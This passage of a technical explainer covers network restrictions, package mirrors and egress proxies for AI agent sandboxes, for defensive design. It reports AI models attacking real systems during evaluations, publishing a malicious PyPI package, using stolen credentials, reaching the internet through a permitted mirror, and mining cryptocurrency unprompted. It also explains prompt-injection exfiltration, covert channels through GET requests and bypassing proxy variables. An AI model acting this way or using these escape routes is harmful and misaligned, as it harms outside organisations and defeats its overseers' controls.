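# Restricted outbound networking and package mirrors in AI execution environments

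## What restricted outbound networking is

Restricted outbound networking is the practice of limiting which other computers a machine may contact. Network administrators have long applied it to servers that hold sensitive data. AI developers now apply it to AI agents (language models connected to tools) because many agents write and run shell commands, which can open network connections. Most restrictions on egress (traffic that leaves a machine) start from default deny, a rule that blocks every connection not expressly permitted.

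An agent runs its commands inside an execution environment, or sandbox, which is an isolated container or virtual machine. A virtual machine runs its own operating system, while a container shares the host's kernel but has its own files and processes. A separate program, the harness, sends the model's commands to the sandbox and returns their output to the model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026) describes the harness as the layer that supplies an agent's orchestration logic, constraints and feedback.

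Most software-engineering agents work in containers, according to *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), a paper that proposes a lighter substitute. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) describes a typical setup, an Ubuntu system in a Docker container where the model can run any shell command, create and change files, and access network resources. The container protects the host machine from the agent's code, but with Docker's default settings the code can still connect to any address on the internet unless a separate mechanism blocks it.

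### Where agents use these environments

Coding products are the most familiar setting. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes the steps of a task in Codex, the company's coding product. Codex creates a container, copies the user's repository into it, runs a setup script that installs dependencies, and applies the user's internet settings. The agent then runs terminal commands in a loop, editing code and checking the result. Anthropic's equivalent, described in its own *Cloud environments*, gives each session a fresh virtual machine with the repository and common programming tools already in place. In both products, the environment holds source code that may be private.

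Researchers use the same kind of environment for capability and safety evaluations, which measure what an agent does when given a task. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risky behaviour by workplace agents, starts a new container for every run so that no files, sessions or memory carry over. Evaluators restrict web access because an agent may otherwise find a published solution instead of doing the work itself, and rarely to protect private code.

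In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model towards the higher-scoring behaviour. Each attempt needs its own sandbox, and flaws in the sandbox distort the training signal. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, controls network restrictions through a privileged companion process that the agent cannot modify. It also packs the scoring tests' dependencies into the container image, the file from which each container starts, so that scores do not depend on the state of an outside server.

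### An installation as a series of network events

Almost all software work depends on packages that other people wrote. For example, the command `pip install beautifulsoup4` installs Beautiful Soup, a Python library for reading web pages. pip, Python's standard package manager, downloads by default from PyPI, the Python Package Index. PyPI is a registry, a service from which package managers download software. The main registry for JavaScript is npm. Running the install command involves more than a single download, and a network restriction can interrupt the process at several points.

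pip's configuration contains the name pypi.org, but pip needs a numerical address to connect. The environment queries a Domain Name System (DNS) server for the address. This query is itself outbound traffic, so a rule that blocks all egress may stop the installation before any contact with PyPI.

After looking up the address of pypi.org, pip connects to it and negotiates encryption, checking a certificate to confirm that the server is pypi.org. Equipment along the route can then usually see the host's name but not which page pip requests. Many agent environments send outbound traffic through an egress proxy, a server outside the sandbox that checks each request against a policy and forwards the ones it permits. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this for their hosted environments. When pip connects through a proxy, the proxy normally does the name lookup as well.

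**Index request.** pip requests the page `/simple/beautifulsoup4/`. According to PyPI's *Index API*, the response lists every available file for the project with its download address. The JSON form also gives each file's size, upload time and hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents that changes if the file changes. The format is public, and the Python Packaging User Guide's *Simple repository API* defines a repository only by its base address, so any server that returns listings in this form can take PyPI's place. A package mirror is an internal server that does this, supplying packages instead of the public registry. A user points pip at a mirror with the `--index-url` option.

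**Choice of version.** Inside the environment, pip then chooses the latest version that satisfies the user's constraints, ignoring pre-releases unless the user asks for them. PyPI's sample listing for Beautiful Soup ends with version 4.12.3 and a beta of 4.13.0, so pip would install 4.12.3. The same command may install a different version from a later listing. Developers who want the same result every time keep a lockfile, which records the exact version of every dependency, usually with its hash.

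A dependency is a package that another package needs, and Beautiful Soup has several. pip finds these in the package's metadata, which a registry can serve as a small separate file so that pip doesn't have to download the whole package to read it. As pypackaging-native's *Purposes of PyPI* explains, pip then installs whatever the metadata declares, making another index request and choosing another file for each further package. One command can therefore lead to dozens of downloads.

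The download addresses in PyPI's listing point to files.pythonhosted.org rather than pypi.org, so pip has to look up and connect to a second host. The specification allows this because it doesn't restrict where files are hosted. An allowlist, which lists the destinations an environment may contact, therefore has to include both hosts, as GitHub's *Copilot allowlist reference* does. If a mirror copies PyPI's listing without rewriting the addresses, pip will still try to fetch the files from the public host.

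pip compares each file with the hash in the listing. This catches a corrupted download, but as pip's *Secure installs* points out, a hash that arrives from the same remote server is no useful guard against tampering. A hash in the user's own lockfile is, because an attacker who alters the registry's copy cannot alter the user's record.

**Execution of package code.** Python packages come in two main forms. A wheel is a ready-built archive that pip only has to unpack. A source distribution must be built first, so pip runs a program supplied by the package, often after downloading other packages that the build requires. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* stresses that this program can do anything the user can do, including reading credentials. An administrator can predict every host that pip contacts before the program runs, but the program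 can also open its own connections, and their destinations depend on the package.

Wheels remove the danger during installation, but not afterwards. In March 2026 an attacker released a malicious version of litellm, a Python library. It included a file that ran every time Python started, even if the user's program didn't import litellm. The file sent cloud credentials to an outside server.

### Why neither a closed nor an open network will do

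The exchange above cannot finish when the network is closed. Anthropic warns users that package installations fail in an environment set to its "None" access level. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, one user reported that none of their JavaScript projects had worked in Codex. Another replied that the setup script had to install every dependency, because the container had no connection afterwards.

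The obvious remedy is to install everything in advance, but this works only when the developer can predict which packages each task will need. It can also take far more storage. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* cites a figure of up to 6 terabytes for the separate images that thousands of software tasks may require, compared with about 1.1 gigabytes for one shared image in which the model installs what it needs as it works. The gap may be narrower in practice, since *SWE-MiniSandbox* reports using about 5% of the storage of container-based methods by keeping environments as compressed archives.

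Giving the sandbox full network access solves the installation problem but defeats much of the sandbox's purpose. The host machine is still protected, but the data inside the sandbox is not. In an example from OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a user asks Codex to fix a reported bug. The report includes a command, presented as a way to reproduce the bug, that sends the latest code change to an outside server, and the agent runs it. This is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly follows text in a file, web page or tool output as an instruction. The result is exfiltration, the unauthorised movement of data out of an environment. GitHub says it runs its Copilot agent behind a firewall by default because of the risk of exfiltration, and notes that an agent's own surprising behaviour could leak code without any attacker.

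### Five designs

Between the two extremes lie several compromises. The table orders them from strictest to loosest.

| Design | What the environment can contact | How a new package arrives |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Nothing | Someone adds it to the image beforehand |
| Synchronised mirror | One internal server | From a stock that a separate process filled in advance |
| Pull-through cache | One internal server, which can itself contact a public registry | The server fetches it on the first request and keeps a copy |
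| Allowlisted public registries | Named public hosts | Directly from the registry |
| Open internet | Any host | From anywhere |

"No network" rarely means no connections at all. The agent's model usually runs on other machines, so the environment has to exchange text with it. Products also allow other connections. At Anthropic's "None" level, a session can still work with GitHub through a dedicated proxy. Kiro, another coding agent, also keeps a route to GitHub at its strictest level, according to its settings guide, *Internet Access*. Someone judging such an environment needs the list of exceptions as well as the name of the setting.

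The two kinds of mirror look identical from inside the sandbox because the firewall permits a single address either way. An agent's requests to a synchronised mirror never cause outside traffic, whereas a pull-through cache contacts the internet on the agent's behalf when the agent requests a package that isn't cached. The restriction is then only as good as the cache's handling of requests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents reached the internet through the package mirror they had permission to use.

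Coding products commonly use an allowlist that includes public registries. GitHub enables such a list by default, as does Anthropic for new environments. OpenAI offers one called "Common dependencies" to users who turn on the agent's internet access. These lists cover far more than registries. Anthropic's includes every subdomain of amazonaws.com and googleapis.com, where many unrelated customers run services and store files, and OpenAI's includes google.com and github.com. An environment with such a list is therefore closer to the open internet than its place in the table suggests.

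Some environments still allow open access. The containers in *AgentS4D* allow outbound internet traffic, although no task includes an instruction to use it. The web, mail and messaging services the tasks involve are all controlled substitutes that record each request. Codex gives its setup scripts full internet access and removes it before the agent starts, so one environment can use two of the five designs in sequence.

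### An example project

The test case is a small invented project that collects web pages, sorts them by topic and stores the results in a database. It has four outside dependencies.

| Dependency | What it is | Hosts it needs |
|---|---|---|
| `beautifulsoup4` 4.12.3 | A plain Python package, available as a wheel | pypi.org, files.pythonhosted.org |
| `prisma` | A JavaScript database toolkit that downloads a compiled file during installation | registry.npmjs.org, binaries.prisma.sh |
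| `page-tools` 1.3.1 | An invented Python library that exists only in a Git repository | github.com |
| A text-classification model | A large file on Hugging Face, a hosting service for AI models | huggingface.co, plus the storage hosts to which it redirects downloads |

Beautiful Soup follows the path described above, and any of the mirror designs can supply it.

Prisma's package comes from the npm registry, but its installation script then downloads the compiled file from Prisma's own server, which a registry mirror does not cover. One user in the Codex forum thread got past similar failures by telling the package manager to skip installation scripts. The installation then finishes without an error, but a package that relies on its script may lack a file it needs to run.

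The third dependency bypasses the registry. When given an address such as `git+https://github.com/example/page-tools.git@1.3.1`, pip uses Git to copy the repository, so a PyPI mirror isn't involved. Such a dependency also causes problems with hash checking, because if any requirement has a hash, pip by default requires one for all of them, and a Git address can't provide one. A recent option relaxes this rule.

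The model file is not a package, and it usually downloads when the program first runs rather than during installation. A setup script that only installs packages won't download it, and the failure will appear later, when the agent may already be offline.

If the environment allowed only the domains on OpenAI's published "Common dependencies" list, the project could download Beautiful Soup, the Git library and the first part of Prisma. It could not download Prisma's compiled file or the model, because the list doesn't include binaries.prisma.sh or huggingface.co.

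## Deciding what the restriction must stop

Whether to add Prisma's server and Hugging Face to the example project's allowlist depends on what the restriction is for. A company that lets an agent work on private code worries mostly that the code will leak. A laboratory that tests a model on invented problems may have no secrets in the sandbox, but it needs the model to solve the problems unaided and without interfering with other people's computers. Security engineers record such concerns in a threat model, which lists the harms to prevent and how each could happen.

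### Four harms

The most familiar harm is data leaving the environment, such as source code, customer records, or credentials like passwords and access keys. Credentials are often the worst loss because whoever obtains them can get into other systems.

Malicious code can enter the environment, usually inside a package. It may do little lasting damage in a throwaway training sandbox, but in a coding product it can end up in the project and later run on the company's servers, where no sandbox contains it. OpenAI also warns of a legal risk, that an agent may bring in material with licence restrictions.

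Blocking access to test answers matters only to people who evaluate or train models. If a model downloads the solution to its task, its score is meaningless, and in training that score rewards it for looking up answers.

Finally, an agent can attack somebody else's system from the sandbox. Few allowlists account for this. Most were built to stop data from leaving, according to GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026). In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic concedes that a capable agent is a substantial threat to others even inside a test environment that may look low-risk because its contents are purely fictional.

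Older classifications don't cover all of this. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) lists three kinds of violation: unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of it, and denial of its use. A leaked test answer doesn't fit neatly into any of them, and an attack on an outsider fits only from the victim's point of view.

An egress rule affects all four harms, since packages and answers normally arrive as replies to requests from the sandbox. But a host can be acceptable for one purpose and not for another. Prisma's server supplies a compiled program, so the main worry is malicious code. Hugging Face lets users upload models and datasets, so it can receive stolen data and may also hold the answers to a public test. A web developer might reasonably allow Hugging Face, but an evaluator would do better to copy the one model file needed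 into the image beforehand.

### Three sources

Each harm can begin with injected instructions, a malicious package or the model's own behaviour. A defence against one of these may be useless against the others.

Injected instructions work because a language model receives everything as one sequence of text. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that the model cannot reliably distinguish its user's request from a command in a web page it is reading. Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", doubts that filters will solve this. Vendors advertise products that catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep rewording the text until something gets through.

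A malicious package such as the litellm release can work without the model following any instructions, so training the model to resist suspicious ones does not stop it. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues argue in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) that prompt injection is only one part of a wider security problem. They cite hundreds of malicious "skills" that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, documented in February 2026. A skill is a written guide to a task that can come with its own programs, so one download may contain both injected instructions and malicious code. Their study covers personal assistants that users extend themselves and excludes coding agents, whose environments are usually more tightly controlled.

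The model's own behaviour can be a problem even without an attacker. A model that can't finish a task by the intended route may look for another, and a network connection gives it more to try. GitLab reports that a stuck model's reasoning in the July 2026 OpenAI incident included the words "perhaps answer online". An operator judging an allowlist should therefore consider whether any permitted service could help the model take a shortcut, as well as whether a thief could use it to collect data.

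### Harm without an attacker

The best-documented examples come from Anthropic's tests of its own models. The company reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity evaluations and, in July 2026, disclosed three incidents in which models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models were told to break into fictional targets and that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

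In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI to reach its fictional target. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. The incident harmed only outsiders. Nobody had injected an instruction, and the sandbox held nothing worth stealing.

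The model had been instructed to attack something, which is unusual, and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it applies to released models. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In July it said the model had believed its targets were simulated. In September, after replaying the run with altered evidence, it concluded instead that the model had interpreted the evidence selectively and acted recklessly. Clearer signs that the environment was real made little difference to the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

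The September assessment added a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the four, and believes that none would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is a good reason to restrict the network even when the sandbox contains no secrets.

In another case, testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). During the test, in July, Mythos 5 tried and failed to get malicious code into a real GitHub project. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes the findings, which the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic published in October 2026. When Anthropic restarted the model from a particular point in the transcript, it began the attack in 83% of runs, compared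 with 0 to 13% for three other models. An operator who has seen one model behave well therefore has little assurance that the next one will.

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from an Alibaba-affiliated team, describes unexpected network connections during the training of an agent called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic from the training servers that looked like cryptocurrency mining, along with attempts to reach machines on the internal network. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an intruder, but when they compared the alerts with their training logs, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. In one episode, the agent had opened a connection that let an outside computer reach back into the server. The agent hadn't been prompted to do any of this, and its tasks didn't require it.

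This evidence is thinner than Anthropic's. The account doesn't include a count of the episodes, and the team inferred from its logs that the behaviour was a side effect of reinforcement learning. If the team is right, an operator can't predict every connection by asking what would help with the task, because mining cryptocurrency wouldn't. The attempts on internal machines also show that egress rules have to cover the operator's own network as well as the internet. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the researchers responded by tightening restrictions.

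### The lethal trifecta

According to Willison, an attacker can use injected instructions to steal data when an agent has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta".

OpenAI's example of the malicious bug report has all of these. The repository is private data, the bug report is untrusted content, and the command in the report sends a POST request, a type normally used to submit data, to an outside server, httpbin.org. The attack fails if any of these elements is missing.

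External communication is usually the easiest part to remove. A coding agent is of little use without the repository, and untrusted content is hard to keep out because, as OpenAI points out, an injected instruction could be in a dependency's README file. But much coding work needs no network once the packages are installed. An administrator can also block the connection outside the model, where injected text has no influence. The model may still follow the instructions in the bug report and run the command, but the command cannot reach httpbin.org. Willison lists flaws of this kind in products from Microsoft, GitHub, Google and others, and says the vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route by which data could leave.

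In *Sandlock*, a paper on a sandboxing tool, Wang and Zheng (2026) object that a legitimate step often needs private data, untrusted content and network access together. For example, an agent that updates a private project to a new version of a library may have to read the project's code, read the library's release notes and download the package. They recommend splitting such a task into stages, so that the stage that reads untrusted content has no network access and the stage with network access never receives that content.

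The trifecta of private data, injected text and external communication is a test only for data theft. In Anthropic's evaluations, external communication was enough to cause harm without any valuable private data or injected text.

### Why a read-only connection still leaks

Blocking POST requests may look like an easier way to prevent data theft. OpenAI lets users limit Codex to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which normally retrieve information. This setting would stop the command in the bug report. Willison (2025), in *Codex agent internet access*, calls the advice to use it wise, because any of the 71 domains on OpenAI's preset allowlist might offer a way to send data out.

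A GET request can send information out, because the sender chooses the address. A program that has found the password `tulip42` can request the page `example.com/tulip42`. Even if the page doesn't exist, the server's owner can read the password in the server's log.

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagines a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to confine the program so that it can't pass information to anyone else. But the program's owner must receive a copy of the bill, and the program can encode data in it. Restricting the bill's format reduces the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but eliminating it takes much more drastic measures.

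Another of Lampson's examples is closer to the GET request. The program has permission only to read certain files, which the program's owner can write to. If the system stops anyone writing to a file while someone else is reading it, the owner can tell when the program has a file open. The program can then send its owner a stream of bits by opening and closing files, without writing anything.

A program that chooses one of *N* possible requests can convey up to log₂ *N* bits per request through such a channel. If it can choose among 1,024 package names, each request conveys up to 10 bits, and 26 requests are enough for a 256-bit encryption key. If it can choose any address, one request is enough. The attacker also has to observe the requests, which is trivial on their own server and harder on a public registry.

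Lampson considers total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program, sufficient but impractical. His transitivity rule is more useful. If a confined program calls a program that the customer doesn't trust, the customer must confine that program too. This rule applies to a pull-through cache, so an operator must either limit what the cache can contact or trust it completely. GitLab draws a similar lesson from the July 2026 incident, warning that an agent that takes over a permitted service can reach whatever that service can reach.

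Lampson proposes that the customer determine the contents of channels like the bill in advance, much as a company does with a purchase order. A lockfile can serve this purpose for packages. If a person has approved the list and a fixed script downloads it before the agent starts, the requests contain nothing the agent chose.

An agent that needs to choose packages as it works can use a synchronised mirror, which records its requests in a log that only the operator should be able to read. A pull-through cache passes some of the agent's choices on to the public registry. Lampson suggests limiting the capacity of covert channels, which were not designed to carry information, if preventing the leak entirely would take too many resources.

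### Granting only what the task needs

Since some leakage may be unavoidable, an operator needs a rule for how much access to grant. Saltzer and Schroeder propose least privilege, under which each program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse. The example project's need for Beautiful Soup justifies allowing downloads from a package index but not uploads to one. The same rule applies to data, since a credential that isn't in the sandbox can't leak from it.

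The principle of fail-safe defaults is the reason to start from default deny. If an administrator forgets to permit a necessary host, an installation fails and someone complains. A host missing from a list of forbidden ones may go unnoticed because everything keeps working.

They also advise designers to minimise the mechanisms that users share, because information could pass between users through any of them. A package mirror that serves many sandboxes is such a mechanism, even if the sandboxes are otherwise isolated from each other.

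Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. Wang and Zheng point out that an operator must write a fixed policy before the agent decides what to run. A policy that is too narrow stops legitimate work, while one that covers every conceivable need is close to open access. Their tool lets the program that runs the agent tighten the policy during a task, for example by removing network access after installation finishes.

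### Harms and controls

The table shows the risk that remains under each control, assuming the control works. "All" means the control has no direct effect on that harm. An operator would normally combine the controls in the last three rows with one of the network designs above them.

| Control | Data leaving | Malicious code arriving | Test answers arriving | Attacks on outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
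| No network | Data sent through exempt connections, such as the one to the model | Code already in the image | Answers already in the image | Attacks through exempt connections |
| Synchronised mirror | Data that reaches the mirror, if others can read it there | Malicious versions already in stock | Answers inside stocked packages | Attacks through the mirror, if an agent takes it over |
| Pull-through cache | Information encoded in requests that the cache forwards | Malicious packages on the public registry | Answers inside published packages | Attacks through the cache, if it has a flaw |
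| Allowlisted public hosts | Data sent to any listed host | Malicious code on any listed host | Answers on any listed host | Attacks on listed hosts and their users |
| GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests only | Data encoded in addresses | All | All | Attacks that need only these requests |
| Lockfile with hashes | All | Malicious versions that the lockfile already includes | Answers inside approved packages or from other sources | All |
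| No credentials in the sandbox | Source code and other private files | All | All | Attacks that don't need those credentials |

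## Choosing when the environment may use the network

Much coding work needs no network once the packages are installed, so an operator can open the network for installation and close it before the model issues its first command. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* calls this arrangement in Codex a "two-phase runtime model".

### Setup and agent phases in Codex

In the setup phase, a fixed script installs the dependencies. In the agent phase, the model issues commands. A setup script for the example project might look like this:

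```bash
pip install beautifulsoup4==4.12.3 huggingface_hub
pip install git+https://github.com/example/page-tools.git@1.3.1
npm ci
hf download example/topic-model
```

While this script runs with full internet access, it can also read any secrets the user has stored for the environment, such as a password for a private registry. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Codex then removes the secrets and applies the user's setting for agent internet access, which is off by default. The model starts work only after that.

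The environment can download all four of the project's dependencies this way, including Prisma's compiled file and the text-classification model, without an allowlist. The design also protects against the malicious bug report in OpenAI's example, because the network is closed by the time the agent reads the report.

Removing the secrets helps only if the script hasn't copied them somewhere else. Codex runs the script in its own shell session, so variables that the script exports disappear before the agent phase. To keep them, OpenAI suggests adding them to the shell's startup file, `~/.bashrc`. The agent could still read a secret saved there, or a registry password that the script wrote into a package manager's configuration file. Similarly, Cursor's *Cloud Environment Setup* guide says that a saved snapshot can include `.env.local` files, which often hold credentials, and that agents can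 then read them. Codex's ordinary environment variables last for the whole task, so they are the wrong place for a password.

### What a cached container keeps

Running the setup script for every task would be slow, so Codex caches the container's state for up to 12 hours. It fills the cache by checking out the repository's default branch and running the setup script. A later task resumes from the cached state, checks out its own branch and runs a maintenance script if the user has written one.

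The maintenance script matters when branches need different dependencies. For example, the default branch might use Beautiful Soup 4.12.3 while the task's branch needs a newer version. The cached container holds 4.12.3, but a maintenance script that runs pip again can install the newer version before the agent goes offline. Without the script, the agent works with the wrong version and cannot replace it.

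Codex discards the cache automatically when the user changes the setup script, the maintenance script, the environment variables or the secrets, but not when the project's list of dependencies changes. If the repository changes so much that the cached state no longer works, OpenAI tells users to select "Reset cache". GitLab, whose agents run in the same automated pipelines as its customers' builds and tests, has a neater solution. According to GitLab's *Configure flow execution*, a team can tie a cache to the contents of up to ten files. If one is the lockfile, any change to it produces a new cache.

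Anthropic keeps its snapshots for about seven days and rebuilds them when the user changes the setup script or the allowed hosts. It saves a snapshot only if the setup finishes within about five minutes, so a large model download could prevent the save.

Among Codex's business customers, everyone with access to an environment shares its cache. A malicious package that enters the cache during one person's setup could therefore reach colleagues' containers until the cache expires or somebody resets it.

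### Three ways to have dependencies ready

A setup script is a compromise between building a complete image for each project and letting the agent install whatever it needs.

| | Prebuilt image | Setup script | Installation by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| When installation needs the network | During the image build, before any task | At the start of a task, or when the cache needs rebuilding | At any point in the task |
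| Who chooses the packages | The author of the image | The author of the script | The model |
| What the operator stores | One image per project or task | A shared image and a cache for each environment | One shared image |
| Main delay | Rebuilding the image after a change | Running the script when there is no cache | Repeating the installation in every new sandbox |

The main advantage of building an environment in advance is that a failed build doesn't have to interrupt work. In Cursor, a team can describe the system software in a Dockerfile, the usual recipe for a container image, and add an install script for the project's packages. Cursor runs both in the background and saves the resulting disk as a "Build", from which new agents start. If a Build fails, agents keep using the last successful one, so a registry outage only delays an update. Anthropic's setup script, by contrast, runs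 when a session starts, and an error in it can prevent the session from starting.

*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* compares preconfigured images with installation at run time. The run-time approach uses a 1.1-gigabyte shared image that contains only Python and a few scientific libraries. The preconfigured images take up far more space. The largest set, for the software task collection SWE-Gym, takes 6 terabytes, while SWE-smith, another collection, takes 295 gigabytes and SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, takes 257 gigabytes.

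The difference in storage is still enormous, but the large collections package real software projects, each with its own dependencies, while the shared image mostly served questions in mathematics, science and document reading. The paper compares designs and storage but doesn't test whether models solve the same tasks more often under one arrangement than the other. Using the shared image also increases network traffic, because each new container has to download its packages again.

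In one of the paper's examples, a model had to predict the properties of chemical compounds from their names alone. At run time it installed RDKit, a chemistry library, which failed to import because of a conflict with the installed version of NumPy. The model installed Java and OPSIN, a tool that converts names into molecular structures, and had the structures by its eighteenth turn. An image author who had foreseen the task could have made most of this work unnecessary, but few would have foreseen it. This is the best argument for letting the agent install software. In chemistry, 18.4% of the stronger models' turns involved a package installation or some other network request.

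The models had open internet access throughout. To stop them from looking up answers, the researchers reworded the test problems and checked a sample of the runs by hand. Checking runs by hand would take a lot of work in a training run with thousands of tasks.

### What the setup phase leaves exposed

Closing the network before the agent starts protects against injected instructions, but much less against a malicious package. The package's code can run during setup with access to the open network, the whole repository and the stored secrets, which is more access than the agent has by default.

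Installing only wheels doesn't prevent this. If the first `pip` command in the script above installed a package like the malicious litellm release, that package would run when the second command started Python, while the network was still open. Operators can reduce the damage by giving the setup phase only the secrets it needs, ideally a registry password that permits downloads and nothing else.

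Anthropic's cloud sessions expose less during setup. The setup script has the same network level as the session, by default an allowlist. Anthropic also stores keys as "network secrets", which a proxy outside the virtual machine adds to requests to hosts the user has chosen. The proxy never adds them to the setup script's requests, so a malicious package can't use them during setup. But a setup script that needs a private registry's password must contain it, and anyone who uses the environment can read the script.

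GitLab's arrangement exposes more. Its agents work in sequences called flows, and a sandbox made by Anthropic limits their network and file access. GitLab runs the setup script before it applies this sandbox, so the network limits don't cover the installation. GitLab's *Security considerations for flow execution* lists what the script can read, including a Git password, a service token and an access token belonging to the user who started the flow.

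That user may not have written the script. Anyone who can change the configuration file can have commands run with the credentials of every colleague who later starts a flow. GitLab therefore recommends protecting the default branch and requiring approval for changes to the file. Because GitLab reads the file only from the default branch, these protections cover the commands in it, but they don't cover the packages those commands install. `requirements.txt` can change after a reviewer approves `pip install -r requirements.txt`, and a flow that runs from another branch would presumably install from that branch's copy.

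The later phase has a weakness too. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, if the sandbox can't start, the flow runs without it unless an administrator has made the sandbox compulsory.

### Research environments without a mirror

Some evaluations need no package access. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent the source code of a flawed program and a description of the flaw. The agent had to produce a file that would crash the program. Its container could contact only a model server and an execution server, which ran each submitted file against the flawed and repaired versions of the program and returned the results.

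The container had neither a compiler nor Python, so the agent couldn't build the program. The researchers left them out because private testing would have made the number of submissions a poor measure of the agent's strategy. In one of the ten tasks, the source archive happened to include a built copy of the program, and agents ran it in 27 of 36 attempts. An operator who relies on a closed network therefore has to inspect the contents of the image as closely as the firewall.

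Program repair is harder to set up this way because the agent normally has to build the program and run its tests. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) prepared a separate image for each of 112 bugs, with that bug's dependencies already installed. They attached each container to an internal network from which it could reach only a proxy for the model.

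In a case study by Le and colleagues, an agent with its usual web tools retrieved the official fix for a bug with its fourth request. Switching off those tools would not have been enough to prevent this, because an agent with a shell can use `curl` instead. Yet none of the existing benchmarks they surveyed enforces isolation at the network level.

Environments like these suit tasks with a fixed set of dependencies. They rule out installing a library or version that isn't in the image, and starting a new project whose dependencies nobody can list in advance. They also favour certain kinds of software. Le and colleagues accepted only projects that they could build and test in their containers in under half an hour, which they acknowledge probably over-represents well-maintained projects. They also warn that an agent that cannot install a dependency needed for a legitimate build will score badly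 for reasons unrelated to its ability.

### A new dependency halfway through a task

Suppose a user asks an agent to make the example project accept PDF files as well as web pages. After reading the code, the agent decides it needs `pypdf`, a Python library that isn't installed.

In Codex's default configuration, `pip install pypdf` fails. The agent can then write its own PDF reader, which would probably be worse, or write code that uses `pypdf` without testing it. An agent quoted in *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies* said after a failed installation that it would try running the tests anyway. For a lasting fix, the user can add `pypdf` to the setup script, which also clears the cache, and start a new task. Adding it only to the project's list of dependencies may not help, because a cached container will still lack the library unless a maintenance script installs it.

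The user could instead turn on internet access for the agent phase, with OpenAI's "Common dependencies" list or a narrower one. The installation would then succeed, but the agent would also have this access while reading untrusted PDF files. Docker's sandbox product has the same problem from the start because it uses one policy for the whole session. Docker's *Network policies* tells users to include the hosts an agent needs during setup as well as those it needs while running.

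With Anthropic's default settings, the agent can install `pypdf` immediately, but the next session won't have it unless someone adds it to the setup script. At the "None" level, the user has to loosen the setting first, and the change takes effect in the running session within about a minute. A Cursor agent can rerun the install script when its branch changes the dependencies, if its network rules allow the download. GitLab keeps the list of permitted domains in the same configuration file as the setup script, so someone has to merge a change into the default branch before a new flow can reach PyPI.

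When Codex runs on a developer's own computer, it can ask for permission to run a command that needs the network. The user can approve this one installation and keep everything else offline. This is the most precise arrangement, but somebody must be present and know whether `pypdf` is the right package. OpenAI also offers a reviewing model that can answer these requests in the user's place.

Sandlock, the tool by Wang and Zheng, can apply a separate policy to each command, so it can allow network access during an installation and block it during the tests that follow. Tightening the policy partway through a single command is less safe, because the program controlling the sandbox would have to detect when the tests start, and malicious code can evade a check on a program's name. Starting a new sandbox takes about 6 milliseconds, so an agent that discovers it needs `pypdf` could get network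 access for that installation alone.

In García-Carrasco's and Le's research environments, the agent cannot get `pypdf`. The operator would have to notice the failure afterwards, rebuild the image and repeat the run. A package mirror would avoid this, but the connection to it would be open for the whole task, and the connection's safety would depend on the mirror.

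## Enforcing the limit on outbound traffic

An open connection to a package mirror is safe only if the environment has no other way out. An operator can start with a network that has no direct route to the internet and add an egress proxy as the only exit. The proxy can apply rules about names, addresses, ports and request methods. A setup that leaves a direct route open may look the same in everyday use, because ordinary tools go through the proxy anyway.

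### Why proxy settings enforce nothing

The quickest way to send traffic through a proxy is to set environment variables:

```bash
export HTTP_PROXY=http://proxy:8080
export HTTPS_PROXY=http://proxy:8080
```

pip, curl and most other tools read these variables and send their requests to the proxy. They do so only by convention, and nothing stops a program from connecting directly. In *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, simedw, a developer who describes a production system at the AI company V7, demonstrates this with a few lines of Python. The script opens a connection straight to a forbidden server and sends it the word "secret". It never looks at the variables, so the proxy never receives the request. An agent could also delete the variables with a single command.

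Some programs need their own settings. INNOQ's *I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network*, by a developer at a software consultancy, gives the example of Gradle, a Java build tool that needed its own configuration file. In simedw's system, the variables are still present, but only to help tools find the proxy.

### Removing the direct route

Docker can create an internal network, whose containers can contact each other but have no default route to the outside. simedw attaches the sandbox to such a network, and the proxy to both this network and an ordinary one. The Python script then fails because the sandbox has no route to the forbidden server.

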